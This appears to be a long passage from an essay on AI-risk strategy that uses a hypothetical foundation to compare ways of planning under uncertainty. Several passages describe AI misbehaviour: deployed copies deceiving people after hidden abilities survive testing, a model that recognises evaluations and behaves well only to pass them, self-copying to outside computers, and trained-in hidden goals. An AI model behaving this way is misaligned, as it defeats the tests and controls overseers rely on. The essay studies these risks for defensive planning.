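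The stories also call for different actions, some of which conflict. To bring about a ban, Cappelen and colleagues recommend using AI accidents to win support, while oversight requires people to prevent accidents. For alignment, they recommend cooperating with AI systems so that they are content to live alongside people, yet they name human plans to control AI as one source of conflict. The formula for alternative routes assumes that work on one route doesn't damage another, so someone building a breadth-first plan has to check whether that is true.

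### Assumptions that people adopt because they need them

Multiplying cautious estimates can make a plan look worse than it is, but people also overestimate how likely a condition is to be met because their plan depends on it. Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, saw this in an informal exercise with *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally learn by trying things. He asked people to write a complete plan for a level before touching it, and to aim to get it right the first time.

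Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise with him separately. Each decided the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 per cent. When the plans based on these assumptions failed, the researchers found new assumptions, gave them similar probabilities and failed again. Between them they made nine such predictions, all wrong. If the predictions had been independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being right, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 tries.

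Three people playing a deliberately hard game provide very weak evidence about AI strategy. Critics of the exercise also objected that people seldom solve difficult problems by planning everything in advance, and that demanding a perfect plan can lead them to discard ideas that a few experiments would have improved. The reply was that some plans for aligning smarter-than-human AI may be impossible to test without building it, and a failure at that point might leave no chance to try again. How far this reply applies depends on whether tests on weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones.

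A condition is no more likely to be true because a plan needs it, but the mistake is easy to make. The researchers had good reason to look for an assumption under which the level could be solved, and a planner may even have good reason to act as if a favourable condition holds. The foundation's staff could protect themselves from this mistake by asking advisers how likely states are to cooperate before telling them which of the three proposals depends on it.

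## Planning for the futures in which effort can change the outcome

The foundation's staff may have good reason to give the cooperative future extra attention even if they don't expect states to cooperate. That future has only a 20 per cent chance, but the best grant for it is worth 4 basis points in expectation (0.2 × 20), while the best grants for the other two futures are worth 3.2 in total. Some planners therefore weight each future by both its probability and how much their effort would matter in it.

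Anyone who maximises expected value already focuses on the futures in which effort can change the outcome. Planners who adopt this strategy also apply the idea earlier, when deciding which futures to study and plan for at all. That saves work, but it can lead to mistakes they would catch with a full calculation.

### Robust and fragile worlds

In a conversation with the research group AI Impacts, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that few things can each destroy 10 per cent of the future's expected value, because if many could, hardly any value would be left. He took this as a reason to start from optimism about AI. After weighing the arguments for danger, he estimated that AI risk reduces the future's expected value by about 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5 per cent. Rohin Shah summarised the conversation in his *Alignment Newsletter*.

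One reader asked why anyone should assume that the future has much expected value. A defender of the argument answered by comparing two kinds of world. In a fragile world, 100 separate dangers each remove 10 per cent of whatever value is left, while in a robust world they remove none. The fragile world therefore keeps only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the value, or about 1/38,000. Even for someone who is 99 per cent sure that the world is fragile, the robust possibility would contribute about 380 times as much expected value as the fragile one.

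The same reasoning applies to different routes to success within one world. If one route needs a little luck and another needs a hundred lucky breaks, nearly all the expected value comes from the first. The defender concluded that a decision shouldn't depend on a long series of lucky breaks.

Other readers pointed out that Christiano's argument is about where the value lies, not which world is likely. For someone falling from a 90-storey building, most of the remaining expected value may lie in the cases where there is a net below. If he can steer, he should steer towards where a net might be, but he will almost certainly die. The objection seems right. Christiano's argument can help people decide what to do, but it isn't a reason to feel safer.

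Another reader objected that a perfectly robust world needs no help. If the future goes well whatever people do, their effort adds nothing, however valuable that future is. A short calculation shows how much a future's value can differ from the value that effort adds to it.

| World | Value without the effort | Value with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangers of 10%, one of which people cut to 5% | 0.0000266 | 0.0000280 | 0.0000015 |
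| One danger of 10%, which people cut to 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| One danger that removes 90% if people ignore it and 10% if they take it seriously | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| No dangers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cutting one danger from 10 to 5 per cent achieves about 34,000 times as much when it is the only danger as when there are 99 others like it. But people can do the most good in the third scenario, even though its starting value is a ninth of the second's.

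### Why effort matters most when the outcome is close

Winning 1,000 extra votes changes the result of an election only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer than that. Effort to prevent a catastrophe may work similarly. Suppose humanity survives if its total safety effort, plus luck, passes some unknown threshold. Extra effort then changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short, which is most likely when the chance of survival is near 50%.

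The logistic curve describes this pattern. If *P* is the probability of survival, the odds are *P*/(1 − *P*), so an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds, *L*, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*L* = ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)], which is the same as *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

Plotting the probability *P* against its log-odds *L* gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *P* is 1 or 99 per cent. For small changes in log-odds, multiplying the change by the slope gives the approximate change in probability. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to a 50 per cent chance but only about 0.1 to a chance of 1 or 99 per cent. The approximation is rougher for larger changes. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a 50 per cent chance to about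 73 per cent and a 1 per cent chance to about 2.7 per cent.

The curve implies that effort achieves most in futures near 50 per cent, but only if effort gives the same push in every future, and often it won't. Suppose again that the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 96 per cent in the foundation's future 1 and 64 per cent in future 3. An equal push would raise that chance six times as much in future 3. Yet the staff expect Research to add 6 basis points in future 1 and only 1 in future 3, which implies a push about 36 times as strong in future 1, where alignment is easy. A planner has to know how much her own kind of work can shift the odds in a future, as well as how close the chance is to 50 per cent.

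### Tightrope scenarios

In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI gives similar advice without the mathematics. He distinguishes "bumper" scenarios, in which humanity will be fine whatever people do, "waterfall" scenarios, in which nothing can save it, and "tightrope" scenarios, in which the outcome depends on what people do. He advises people working on catastrophic safety risks to plan mostly as if they were in a tightrope scenario.

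The kind of scenario depends on how much protection the world turns out to need. Garfinkel's protections include reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, ways of monitoring AI systems and shutting them down, and legal limits such as licences. The world is in a bumper scenario if weak limits would be enough, and in a waterfall scenario if it would need stronger limits than governments could ever impose. He recommends attending to the cases between these, in which the world needs serious protection that people could plausibly put in place.

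In his own example, set in 2035, a company tests an AI agent that can carry out long plans and far exceeds human skill at many tasks. The company thinks it has removed the agent's dangerous abilities, but they are only dormant. The company runs vast numbers of copies with internet access and can't monitor them all closely. Some copies begin to deceive people, and by the time anyone understands the problem, the damage is very hard to stop. Better tests before release or closer monitoring afterwards might have changed the outcome.

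Garfinkel expects the risk of catastrophe to rise as AI improves and then, if humanity avoids disaster for long enough, to fall back towards zero. People can aim to lower the peak risk and shorten the dangerous period. They could prepare protections in advance, delay the danger, reduce competition between developers, or help institutions make better decisions in general. He thinks even flawed measures, such as unenforced standards and moderately reliable tests, might help.

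He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who remembered sitting in New York and thinking about how far the damage from a bomb like Hiroshima's would reach. When Feynman saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy, because it was so useless. He was wrong about the future and people got to use the bridge, but even a doomed city would have lost very little by building it. Someone who is almost sure of catastrophe can reason the same way about safety work that does no harm if her pessimism turns out to be correct.

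However, planning for only one future can lead to a bad choice. If the foundation planned only for future 2, where a grant can change the most, it would choose Halt, which has the lowest expected value of the three strategies at the starting credences. Halt does harm in futures 1 and 3, which the staff would miss if they considered only future 2. A planner can safely ignore a future only when her actions make no difference in it. Her actions can matter even in a bumper scenario, where a needless halt could delay new medicines.

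A future can also be hopeless for one strategy but promising for another. Campaigning for a treaty can do no good in future 3, but Capacity still adds 2 basis points there. The foundation's staff would have to check whether each strategy could help in a future before treating that future as one that effort can't change.

### Scoring actions by humanity's log-odds of survival

Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed may look hard for a narrow path to survival and end up imagining one. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned against this in a post about "death with dignity". He thought survival was very unlikely because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a plausible plan. He proposed that people judge their actions by how much those actions raise the log-odds of humanity's survival, and he called each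 gain "dignity".

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* presents Yudkowsky's proposal as one of three options for a person who believes that nothing she does could make humanity's survival likely. She could change her psychology, which is hard, or change her beliefs and become more hopeful. Yudkowsky proposes that she instead change her goal to raising the log-odds of survival, because she can succeed at that to any degree, even though humanity either survives or doesn't.

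He warned against reasoning that everyone will die unless some convenient thing is true, and therefore assuming that it is true. He argued that good surprises do happen, but seldom in the particular form a desperate planner has specified. When a different piece of luck arrives, she may be too far from reality to use it. Garfinkel's advice is less prone to this problem because many different worlds would count as a tightrope, but a planner who keeps adding details to the tightrope she wants makes the same mistake.

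Under Yudkowsky's score, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent gains 0.70 in log-odds, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent gains only 0.04. The two improvements are equal in expected value, since each adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. Both methods rank actions the same way if a person is sure of the starting chance and of what each action would do, because a higher probability always means higher log-odds. The rankings can differ if she is uncertain about either.

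Log-odds can make it easier for people with different estimates of the chance of survival to discuss how much a strategy would help. Suppose two researchers agree that a reliable test for deception in AI models would double the odds of survival. The test would raise one researcher's estimate from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the other's from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. The second increase is about 17 times the first in percentage points, but the two are equal in log-odds.

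The log-odds score also removes the temptation to plan mainly for a world one thinks unlikely. A researcher might be 90 per cent sure that humanity's chance of a good outcome is 1 per cent, but allow a 10 per cent chance that she is wrong and the real figure is 50 per cent. If her work would add 0.1 to the log-odds in either case, nearly three quarters of its expected benefit comes from the case in which she is wrong. To maximise expected value, she would plan mainly for that case, and after a few years she might forget that she thinks it unlikely. Under the log-odds score, her work counts the same in both cases, so she gives nine tenths of her attention to the situation she believes she is in.

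But choosing actions by their average gain in log-odds can favour a much worse action. Suppose she finds the two views equally likely and can either raise the chance from 1 to 2 per cent if the pessimistic view is right, or raise it from 50 to 53 per cent if the optimistic view is right. The first action adds 0.5 percentage points on average and the second adds 1.5. Their average gains in log-odds are 0.35 and 0.06, so choosing by log-odds would favour the first action, which does a third as much good. Raising the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000 would score about as well as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent.

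In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish says he finds the mindset of dying with dignity demotivating. He doesn't expect it to help him raise the log-odds of survival, even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger and about maximising them. Readers of Yudkowsky's post reacted in opposite ways, and at least one decided to work on alignment because of it. A planner can get most of the benefit of log-odds by using them to discuss how strong a measure is, then converting the answer into probability before deciding what to do.

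### Short and long AI timelines

People also have to decide which AI timeline to plan for. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some threshold, such as doing all AI research without human help. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, and a strategy that suits an early date may be useless for a late one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is correct. It compares timelines in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

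If advanced AI arrived soon, governments and other funders would have little time to join in, so each person already working on the problem would matter more. AI takeover is also probably more likely in that case, and the people trying to prevent it know which companies and techniques to focus on. If advanced AI arrived later, they would have more time to learn, train researchers and raise money. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two to six times larger over eight years.

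In a Forethought note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Each estimated the expected value of a future without takeover, on a scale where a near-best future counts as 1.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

They rate 2027 below 2035 mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower still because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. On these figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should plan for 2027 only if she could cut the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

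The ranking deserves little confidence. MacAskill and Taylor call many of their inputs guesses and say they could easily have reached a different order on another day. They also disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future would be. Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note, but correcting this leaves her order unchanged. More usefully, they point out that a planner should ask what else has to go well for her own success to be worth much.

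They conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably plan for short timelines if they want to prevent a takeover. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People trying to improve the world if it survives have more reason to plan for 2045, since a takeover is less likely to ruin their work if AI arrives late.

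Planners can also account for leverage by weighting each period. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) starts from rough estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier for leverage | Adjusted share |
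|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The multipliers come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin warns that they may be totally wrong. The results depend heavily on them. With milder multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3, the share before 2029 falls to 24 per cent and the share after 2036 rises to 28 per cent.

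The post applies these weights to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40 per cent more effective from then until the end of 2036. With Greenblatt's shares alone, she scores 60 without the degree (15 + 25 + 20) and 63 with it (1.4 × 45), so she should study. With the triple weight on the years before 2029, she scores 90 without the degree and still 63 with it. The two choices score the same when the multiplier is 1.2, so she can decide without knowing its exact value, by judging whether her work in the next two years would matter at least a fifth more than work in the early 2030s.

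Delaney's *What timelines to act on* shows that the same concern with leverage can lead optimists and pessimists to opposite plans. If someone thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger may lie in advanced AI arriving unusually early, so she should plan for early arrival. If she thinks catastrophe is very likely, humanity's best chances may lie in late arrival, so she should plan for that and "play to her outs", as a card player does when only a few cards could still save the game.

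On a logistic curve, whether effort does more good if AI arrives early or late can depend on how optimistic one is about survival. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of survival at 60 per cent if AI arrives early and 98 per cent if it arrives late. The same increase in the log-odds of survival would do about 12 times as much good in the early case as in the late one. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 2 and 40 per cent, it would do about 12 times as much good in the late case. Two people could therefore agree on when AI will arrive and how far their work shifts the odds, yet have good reason to plan for different dates.

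Delaney finds the case for short timelines a little stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks advanced AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. One reason is that people who plan for an early date can change course if it passes, while those who plan for a late date may have no time to catch up. But some work, such as building a community of researchers, can't be rushed at the end.

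The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, also recommends giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities should do more of this, but worries that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence, but he thinks there is only about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Someone certain that the world would change within three years would not start a project that takes so long to grow.

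One reader of *Broad Timelines* replied that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner. That is plausible for much technical research, but less so for public warnings. Ord notes that campaigners who stake their reputation on an early date may be ignored when the danger arrives later.

Delaney recommends that people specialise in different timelines even if they share the same forecasts. Staff at leading AI companies can concentrate on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones. The foundation's three strategies also need different amounts of time. A treaty may require many steps that must happen in sequence, so the campaign for Halt could come too late. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this in the cooperative future, and that a late campaign has no effect there. Halt's average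 gain in that future then falls from 20 basis points to 10. At the starting credences, its expected value drops from 1.6 to −0.4, so the foundation would do better to keep its money than to spend it on Halt.

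## Aiming at near-term goals whose success can be checked

If the foundation funds Capacity, its staff will probably never find out whether the grant prevented a catastrophe. But within three years they can find out whether ministries have hired AI experts and whether those experts can handle a practice emergency. Some planners therefore choose a near-term goal like this, work towards it, and use the results to decide what to do next. They still need a reason to think that reaching the goal would make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't have to plan every step in advance.

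### What people gain from a nearer goal

People who can check their progress can correct their mistakes. Suppose the foundation could place experts in ministries through either short fellowships or permanent posts. Only one of these methods works, but the staff don't know which. If they pick one and keep to it for four years, they get two years of useful work on average. If they can recognise a failure after one year and switch, the average rises to 3.5 years. If it takes them three years to recognise it, the average is 2.5.

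The staff learn little from a single success, though. Suppose a ministry has a 50 per cent chance of building a good AI team without help, and the staff think it equally likely that a grant raises this chance to 70 per cent or has no effect. If the ministry succeeds, they should raise their credence that grants help from 50 to about 58 per cent. If they fund ten such ministries and seven succeed, they should raise it to about 69 per cent, as long as the results are independent. A funder who wants to learn quickly therefore has a reason to pursue several small goals at once.

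Near-term goals also make it easier for people with different final aims to work together. One citizen may want lower taxes for their own sake, while another wants them only because they should raise employment. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1961) points out that a government can cut taxes without making the two agree on whether lower taxes are an end or a means. He thinks that requiring them to agree on this would endanger political stability. Similarly, an AI company may want a reliable test for deception because deceptive products lose customers, and a campaigner may want the same test because she fears an AI takeover. They can work on the test together, though they may later disagree about what to do with a model that fails it.

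Reaching a nearer goal can also give later decision-makers better options. Ministries with expert staff would be better able to judge a proposed halt in 2032, or to respond to an accident that nobody foresaw. The foundation doesn't need to know today which they will face.

### Rumelt's case for nearer goals under uncertainty

The business scholar Richard Rumelt (2011), in *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*, calls a goal close enough to be feasible a "proximate objective". His examples include President Kennedy's goal of landing on the Moon, so a proximate objective can be very ambitious. He adds that what is proximate for one organisation may be distant for another. The president of the United States could aim for a signed AI treaty, while a small campaign group might do better to aim for a parliamentary inquiry.

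The engineers who designed the Surveyor lunar landers didn't know what the Moon's surface was like. Rumelt tells how Phyllis Buwalda resolved that ambiguity for them. In his view, a leader should absorb much of the uncertainty and give the organisation a problem it can solve. The foundation's director could do this by asking her team to prepare ministries for one specific emergency, such as an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control, instead of asking for "readiness for advanced AI". She would take responsibility for the risk that a different emergency comes first.

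In a passage that appears in *Notes from Good Strategy Bad Strategy* (2022), Rumelt argues that the faster a situation changes, the nearer people's objectives have to be, because their foresight gets worse. People can still use forecasts to help choose an objective, but they should increasingly think of strategy as "taking a strong position and creating options".

To use invented numbers, a plan with an 80 per cent chance each year of remaining suitable has about a one-in-three chance of still being suitable after five years. If the yearly chance is only 60 per cent, the plan's overall chance falls to about one in three after two years.

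Rumelt told the McKinsey Quarterly that if companies could calculate what each choice would earn, they could run spreadsheets instead of thinking strategically. The foundation likewise can't rely on its table of basis points to make its choice. A company that chooses badly eventually sees its profits fall, but a foundation that chooses the wrong proximal goal may reach it and never discover the mistake. Rumelt warns that an objective is bad if it is impracticable or fails to address the critical issues, and choosing a nearer goal helps only with the first problem.

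### Lindblom's case for small steps

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each he would trade for the others. He would then compare all possible policies, including abolishing markets. Alternatively, he could set out to keep prices level, consider only a few other goals, and compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the current one. He would expect to adjust the policy repeatedly as he saw the results.

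Lindblom calls the exhaustive approach the "root" method and the more modest one the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons. The economist John Kay describes the branch method as building out step by step from the current situation. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* explains that people who use this method also choose their values and policies together. For example, one of the foundation's advisers may not know how long a delay in AI-designed medicines she would accept until she has to choose between two actual proposals.

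Lindblom's main argument is that the root method demands more than people can do. When he wrote about the US federal budget in 1961, the budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more. He doubted anyone could make all the comparisons a complete review would require. Dividing the work among committees helps, but someone still has to coordinate them, and each committee develops its own goals. He thought attempting a more comprehensive review might make decisions worse. He wrote that some problems are so far beyond human ability that people would do better to flip a coin than to attempt a reasoned solution.

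The foundation's staff could take this as a reason to stop refining their table and try a small grant. But the branch method works only if people can repair their mistakes, as when a ministry reverses a bad round of hiring. Nobody can reverse human extinction. An AI company could also use small comparisons to justify releasing a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, because nothing went wrong the time before. The method therefore suits decisions about how to prepare for dangerous AI much better than decisions about whether to build it.

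Small steps also take time. If officials review their policy every two years and the dangerous period lasts 18 months, they may never get to correct it. They could review it more often, but some results, such as whether a new law changes what companies do, take years to appear.

### From an intervention to the final goal

People who work towards a nearer goal can lose track of why it matters. The foundation's staff can guard against this by describing their work at four levels.

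| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A specific piece of work | The foundation pays for 20 AI experts to spend three years in the ministries of five leading states |
| Proximal goal | A nearer, more checkable aim | Within three years, each government can detect a dangerous AI project in an exercise and order it to stop within a week |
| Theory of victory | An account of how the world could get from today to lasting safety from AI catastrophe | The five governments agree to monitor AI development and block unsafe projects until researchers can show that more capable systems are safe |
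| Final goal | The ultimate purpose | Humanity avoids an AI catastrophe and secures a good future |

The plan can fail between any two levels. The experts may arrive but have no influence over their ministers. The governments may all do well in the exercise but never reach an agreement. Or they may agree and keep the peace for ten years while researchers make no progress.

In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke argues that theories of victory may be more useful for judging strategies than descriptions of possible disasters, because people can more easily design a strategy to reach a particular outcome than to avoid a whole set of them. Yet Katzke found much less published work on how humanity might succeed than on how it might fail.

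Katzke reviews a list by Räuker and Aird of five theories of victory. In the first, many countries set up a system to monitor AI development and enforce limits on it. In the second, the United States and perhaps its allies use their influence to stop dangerous projects. In the third, the leading companies coordinate with each other. In the fourth, a single laboratory builds a minimal aligned AGI and uses it to end the period of danger. In the fifth, humanity muddles through with many different measures and adaptable institutions.

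Ministries with expertise in AI would help governments set up an international system or put pressure on dangerous projects abroad. They would probably contribute less to a voluntary deal between companies, and very little if the outcome depended on one laboratory. Staff who can't tell which of these theories of how to reduce the risk is right can still prefer a near-term goal that would help under several of them.

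### Katzke's three tests for a theory of victory

Katzke suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide people's actions and be sustainable. Another list includes the theory that alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, which Katzke calls more of a hope than a plan. Even if it came true, it would deal only with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and people could still use well-behaved systems to do terrible things.

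The foundation's theory gives better guidance, because it implies that governments need experts, inspectors and the legal power to stop a project. The theory's plausibility depends mainly on whether the five governments would agree. The value of Halt also depends on that agreement, so a funder who thinks it is hopeless would need another reason to fund Capacity.

The test of sustainability concerns what happens after an apparent success. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* each year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is

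1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Katzke therefore wants the yearly risk to keep falling instead of settling at a low, constant level. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, to 0.95 per cent in the second year. The total over a century is then about 18 per cent, and it hardly rises after that, however long humanity survives.

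A constant risk could also be acceptable if it were low enough. At one in a million a year, the total risk over a century is about 0.01 per cent. So the test is whether the total risk stays tolerable, and a steadily falling risk is one way to meet it.

Katzke accepts that the most sustainable theory may not be the most achievable in the near future. People might therefore pursue something easier first, to buy time for a lasting solution. In the foundation's theory, for example, the governments block unsafe projects while researchers look for ways to make AI safe. If the research takes ten years and the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the total risk over that period is nearly 10 per cent.

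### Estimating what the goal is worth

The staff can combine their estimates for the different levels with a simple formula. Let *g* be the chance of reaching the proximal goal, *A* the chance of avoiding catastrophe if they reach it, and *B* the chance of avoiding catastrophe if they don't. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is

*gA* + (1 − *g*)*B* = *B* + *g*(*A* − *B*).

An intervention that raises *g* by an amount *d* therefore adds *d* × (*A* − *B*). In words:

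effect on the final goal = increase in the chance of reaching the proximal goal × difference that reaching it makes.

This assumes that the intervention affects the final goal only through the proximal one. If the foundation recruited its 20 experts from alignment laboratories, the loss of their research could lower both *A* and *B*, and the staff would have to subtract that effect separately.

Suppose the grant raises the chance of reaching Capacity's proximal goal by 20 percentage points in every future. Dividing Capacity's effects in the original table by 0.2 then gives the implied effect of reaching the goal in each future. Now suppose that in future 3, governments would use their new experts to race ahead of their rivals, so reaching the goal would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 20 basis points.

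| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference that reaching the goal makes, original table | +15 | +30 | +10 |
| Effect of the grant | +3 | +6 | +2 |
| Difference that reaching the goal makes, if governments race in future 3 | +15 | +30 | −20 |
| Effect of the grant in that case | +3 | +6 | −4 |

If governments would race, Capacity's expected value at the starting credences falls from 3.2 basis points to 0.8, below Halt's. The maximin choice changes from Capacity to Research, as it would if the staff listed such a race as a separate future.

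Either way, the foundation would see the experts take up their posts and the ministries pass their exercises, and its staff would report a success. They might even double the grant, and if that doubled the increase in the chance of reaching the goal, it would double the harm in future 3.

A fairly small chance of this outcome can change the decision. With credences of 20, 20 and 60 per cent in the three futures, Capacity led Research, 3.0 basis points to 2.6. Research moves ahead if the staff think there is more than a one-in-nine chance that governments in future 3 would race.

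So with a proximal goal, the staff still need an estimate that nobody can check. They can see whether the ministries succeed, and with enough ministries they can estimate how much the grants helped. But they can't learn from these results how much a prepared ministry changes the chance of catastrophe, although surveys of specialists and past cases may offer some evidence. The proximal goal does help them see more clearly where they are guessing. For example, two advisers who disagree about Capacity can find out whether they disagree about what the grant would achieve in the ministries or about what ministers would do with the experts.

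### When a measure drifts from its purpose

Even a well-chosen measure of success tends to become less reliable once people make it their target, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. If the foundation counts the experts it places, for example, its staff may favour ministries that hire easily over those that would have to act in a crisis. Similarly, an expert who joined a ministry to reduce AI risk may support a reckless policy to win promotion, expecting to do more good later.

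The interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its research strategy to try to deal with this problem. Interpretability researchers try to explain how AI models behave, often by studying what happens inside them. The team had aimed for a near-complete account of how models work, but was disappointed by the progress it and others had made. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team now chooses nearer-term problems and tests its methods on practical tasks.

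The team starts with a "North Star", a stepping stone towards a good outcome from AGI. They then choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the North Star. For example, if the North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when people test them, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team asks whether succeeding at the proxy task would make them more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star. If not, they look for another one.

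### The evidence for proxy tasks

Much of the team's evidence comes from its own work in 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These tools break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that people can interpret each one. The team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how much accuracy was enough or what a better score would allow researchers to do.

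A team of researchers learned more about autoencoders by trying them on practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from models. They were better at revealing things that nobody was looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model had learned facts about a particular person or thing. The team decided to do less work on autoencoders, and thinks it would have struggled to decide this confidently without the practical tasks.

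On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to zero. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a pattern of internal activity linked to recognising a test, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The team had found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of effort.

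Google DeepMind presents this as a success for proxy tasks, because researchers could use a current model to test a method they hope to apply to future ones. But if the subtracted pattern included ideas related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, though it says researchers need to check for it.

Lindsey's team also didn't begin with a proxy task. It wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, and ran the experiment. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this approach can work for researchers with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but doesn't expect it to suit most others.

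A researcher can also do well on a proxy task without solving the real problem. The team's example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. Suppose 90 of the 100 lies in a test contain an admission. That detector would score 90 per cent if it caught all of those, while one that catches 60 per cent of lies of every kind would score 60. If only a tenth of the lies in real use contain an admission, the first detector would catch 10 per cent of them and the second would still catch 60.

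The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy task could diverge from its purpose, to test their methods on different data, and to change the task if it stops tracking the North Star. It also advises researchers who are exploring out of curiosity to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once. A drawback of this rule is that people who reconsider their work too often may never finish anything difficult.

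One reader objected that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. The team agrees that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it. But it thinks too many already prefer such work, although it admits that it is hard to tell how crowded the more ambitious research is.

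The team's experience suggests that practical tasks expose weak methods sooner. But this is one group's account of its own work, and there is no similar group that took the other approach to compare it with. It also doesn't show that methods which succeed on today's models will work on far more capable ones. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current models if they arrive soon. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI has less reason to trust practical tasks as proxies.

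### Safeguards, knowledge and capacity to act later

How confident a funder can be that a near-term goal will help depends partly on what other people have to do after she reaches it. Some goals protect people directly, some provide information they need, and others make them better able to act in the future.

| Kind of goal | Example | How to check it | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
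| Direct safeguard | AI companies block models from copying themselves to outside computers | Testers try to get a model past the block | The block has to work against a real attempt by a more capable model |
| Knowledge | Researchers develop a reliable test for deception | Some researchers give models hidden goals, and others try to find them | Someone has to act on the results |
| Capacity to act later | Governments have AI experts and the legal power to stop a project | Officials take part in a realistic exercise | Officials have to use the power, and use it well |

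A direct safeguard needs the fewest further decisions, so it is often the best choice if advanced AI may arrive within a year or two. But each safeguard protects only against particular dangers. For example, a company that blocks copying may still be unprepared for a model that manipulates the company's staff. A funder who pursues this kind of goal therefore needs to be fairly sure which danger matters.

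Knowledge is useful against more dangers, but it helps only if it changes what someone does. The poor results with sparse autoencoders were valuable because Google DeepMind's team moved its researchers to other work. A test for deception would achieve much less if companies released models that failed it. The test's results can also mislead. In one exercise the team describes, researchers had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. They had some of the training documents, so they could partly solve the problem with a clever search. That approach might not work on a real model with a goal that nobody put there on purpose.

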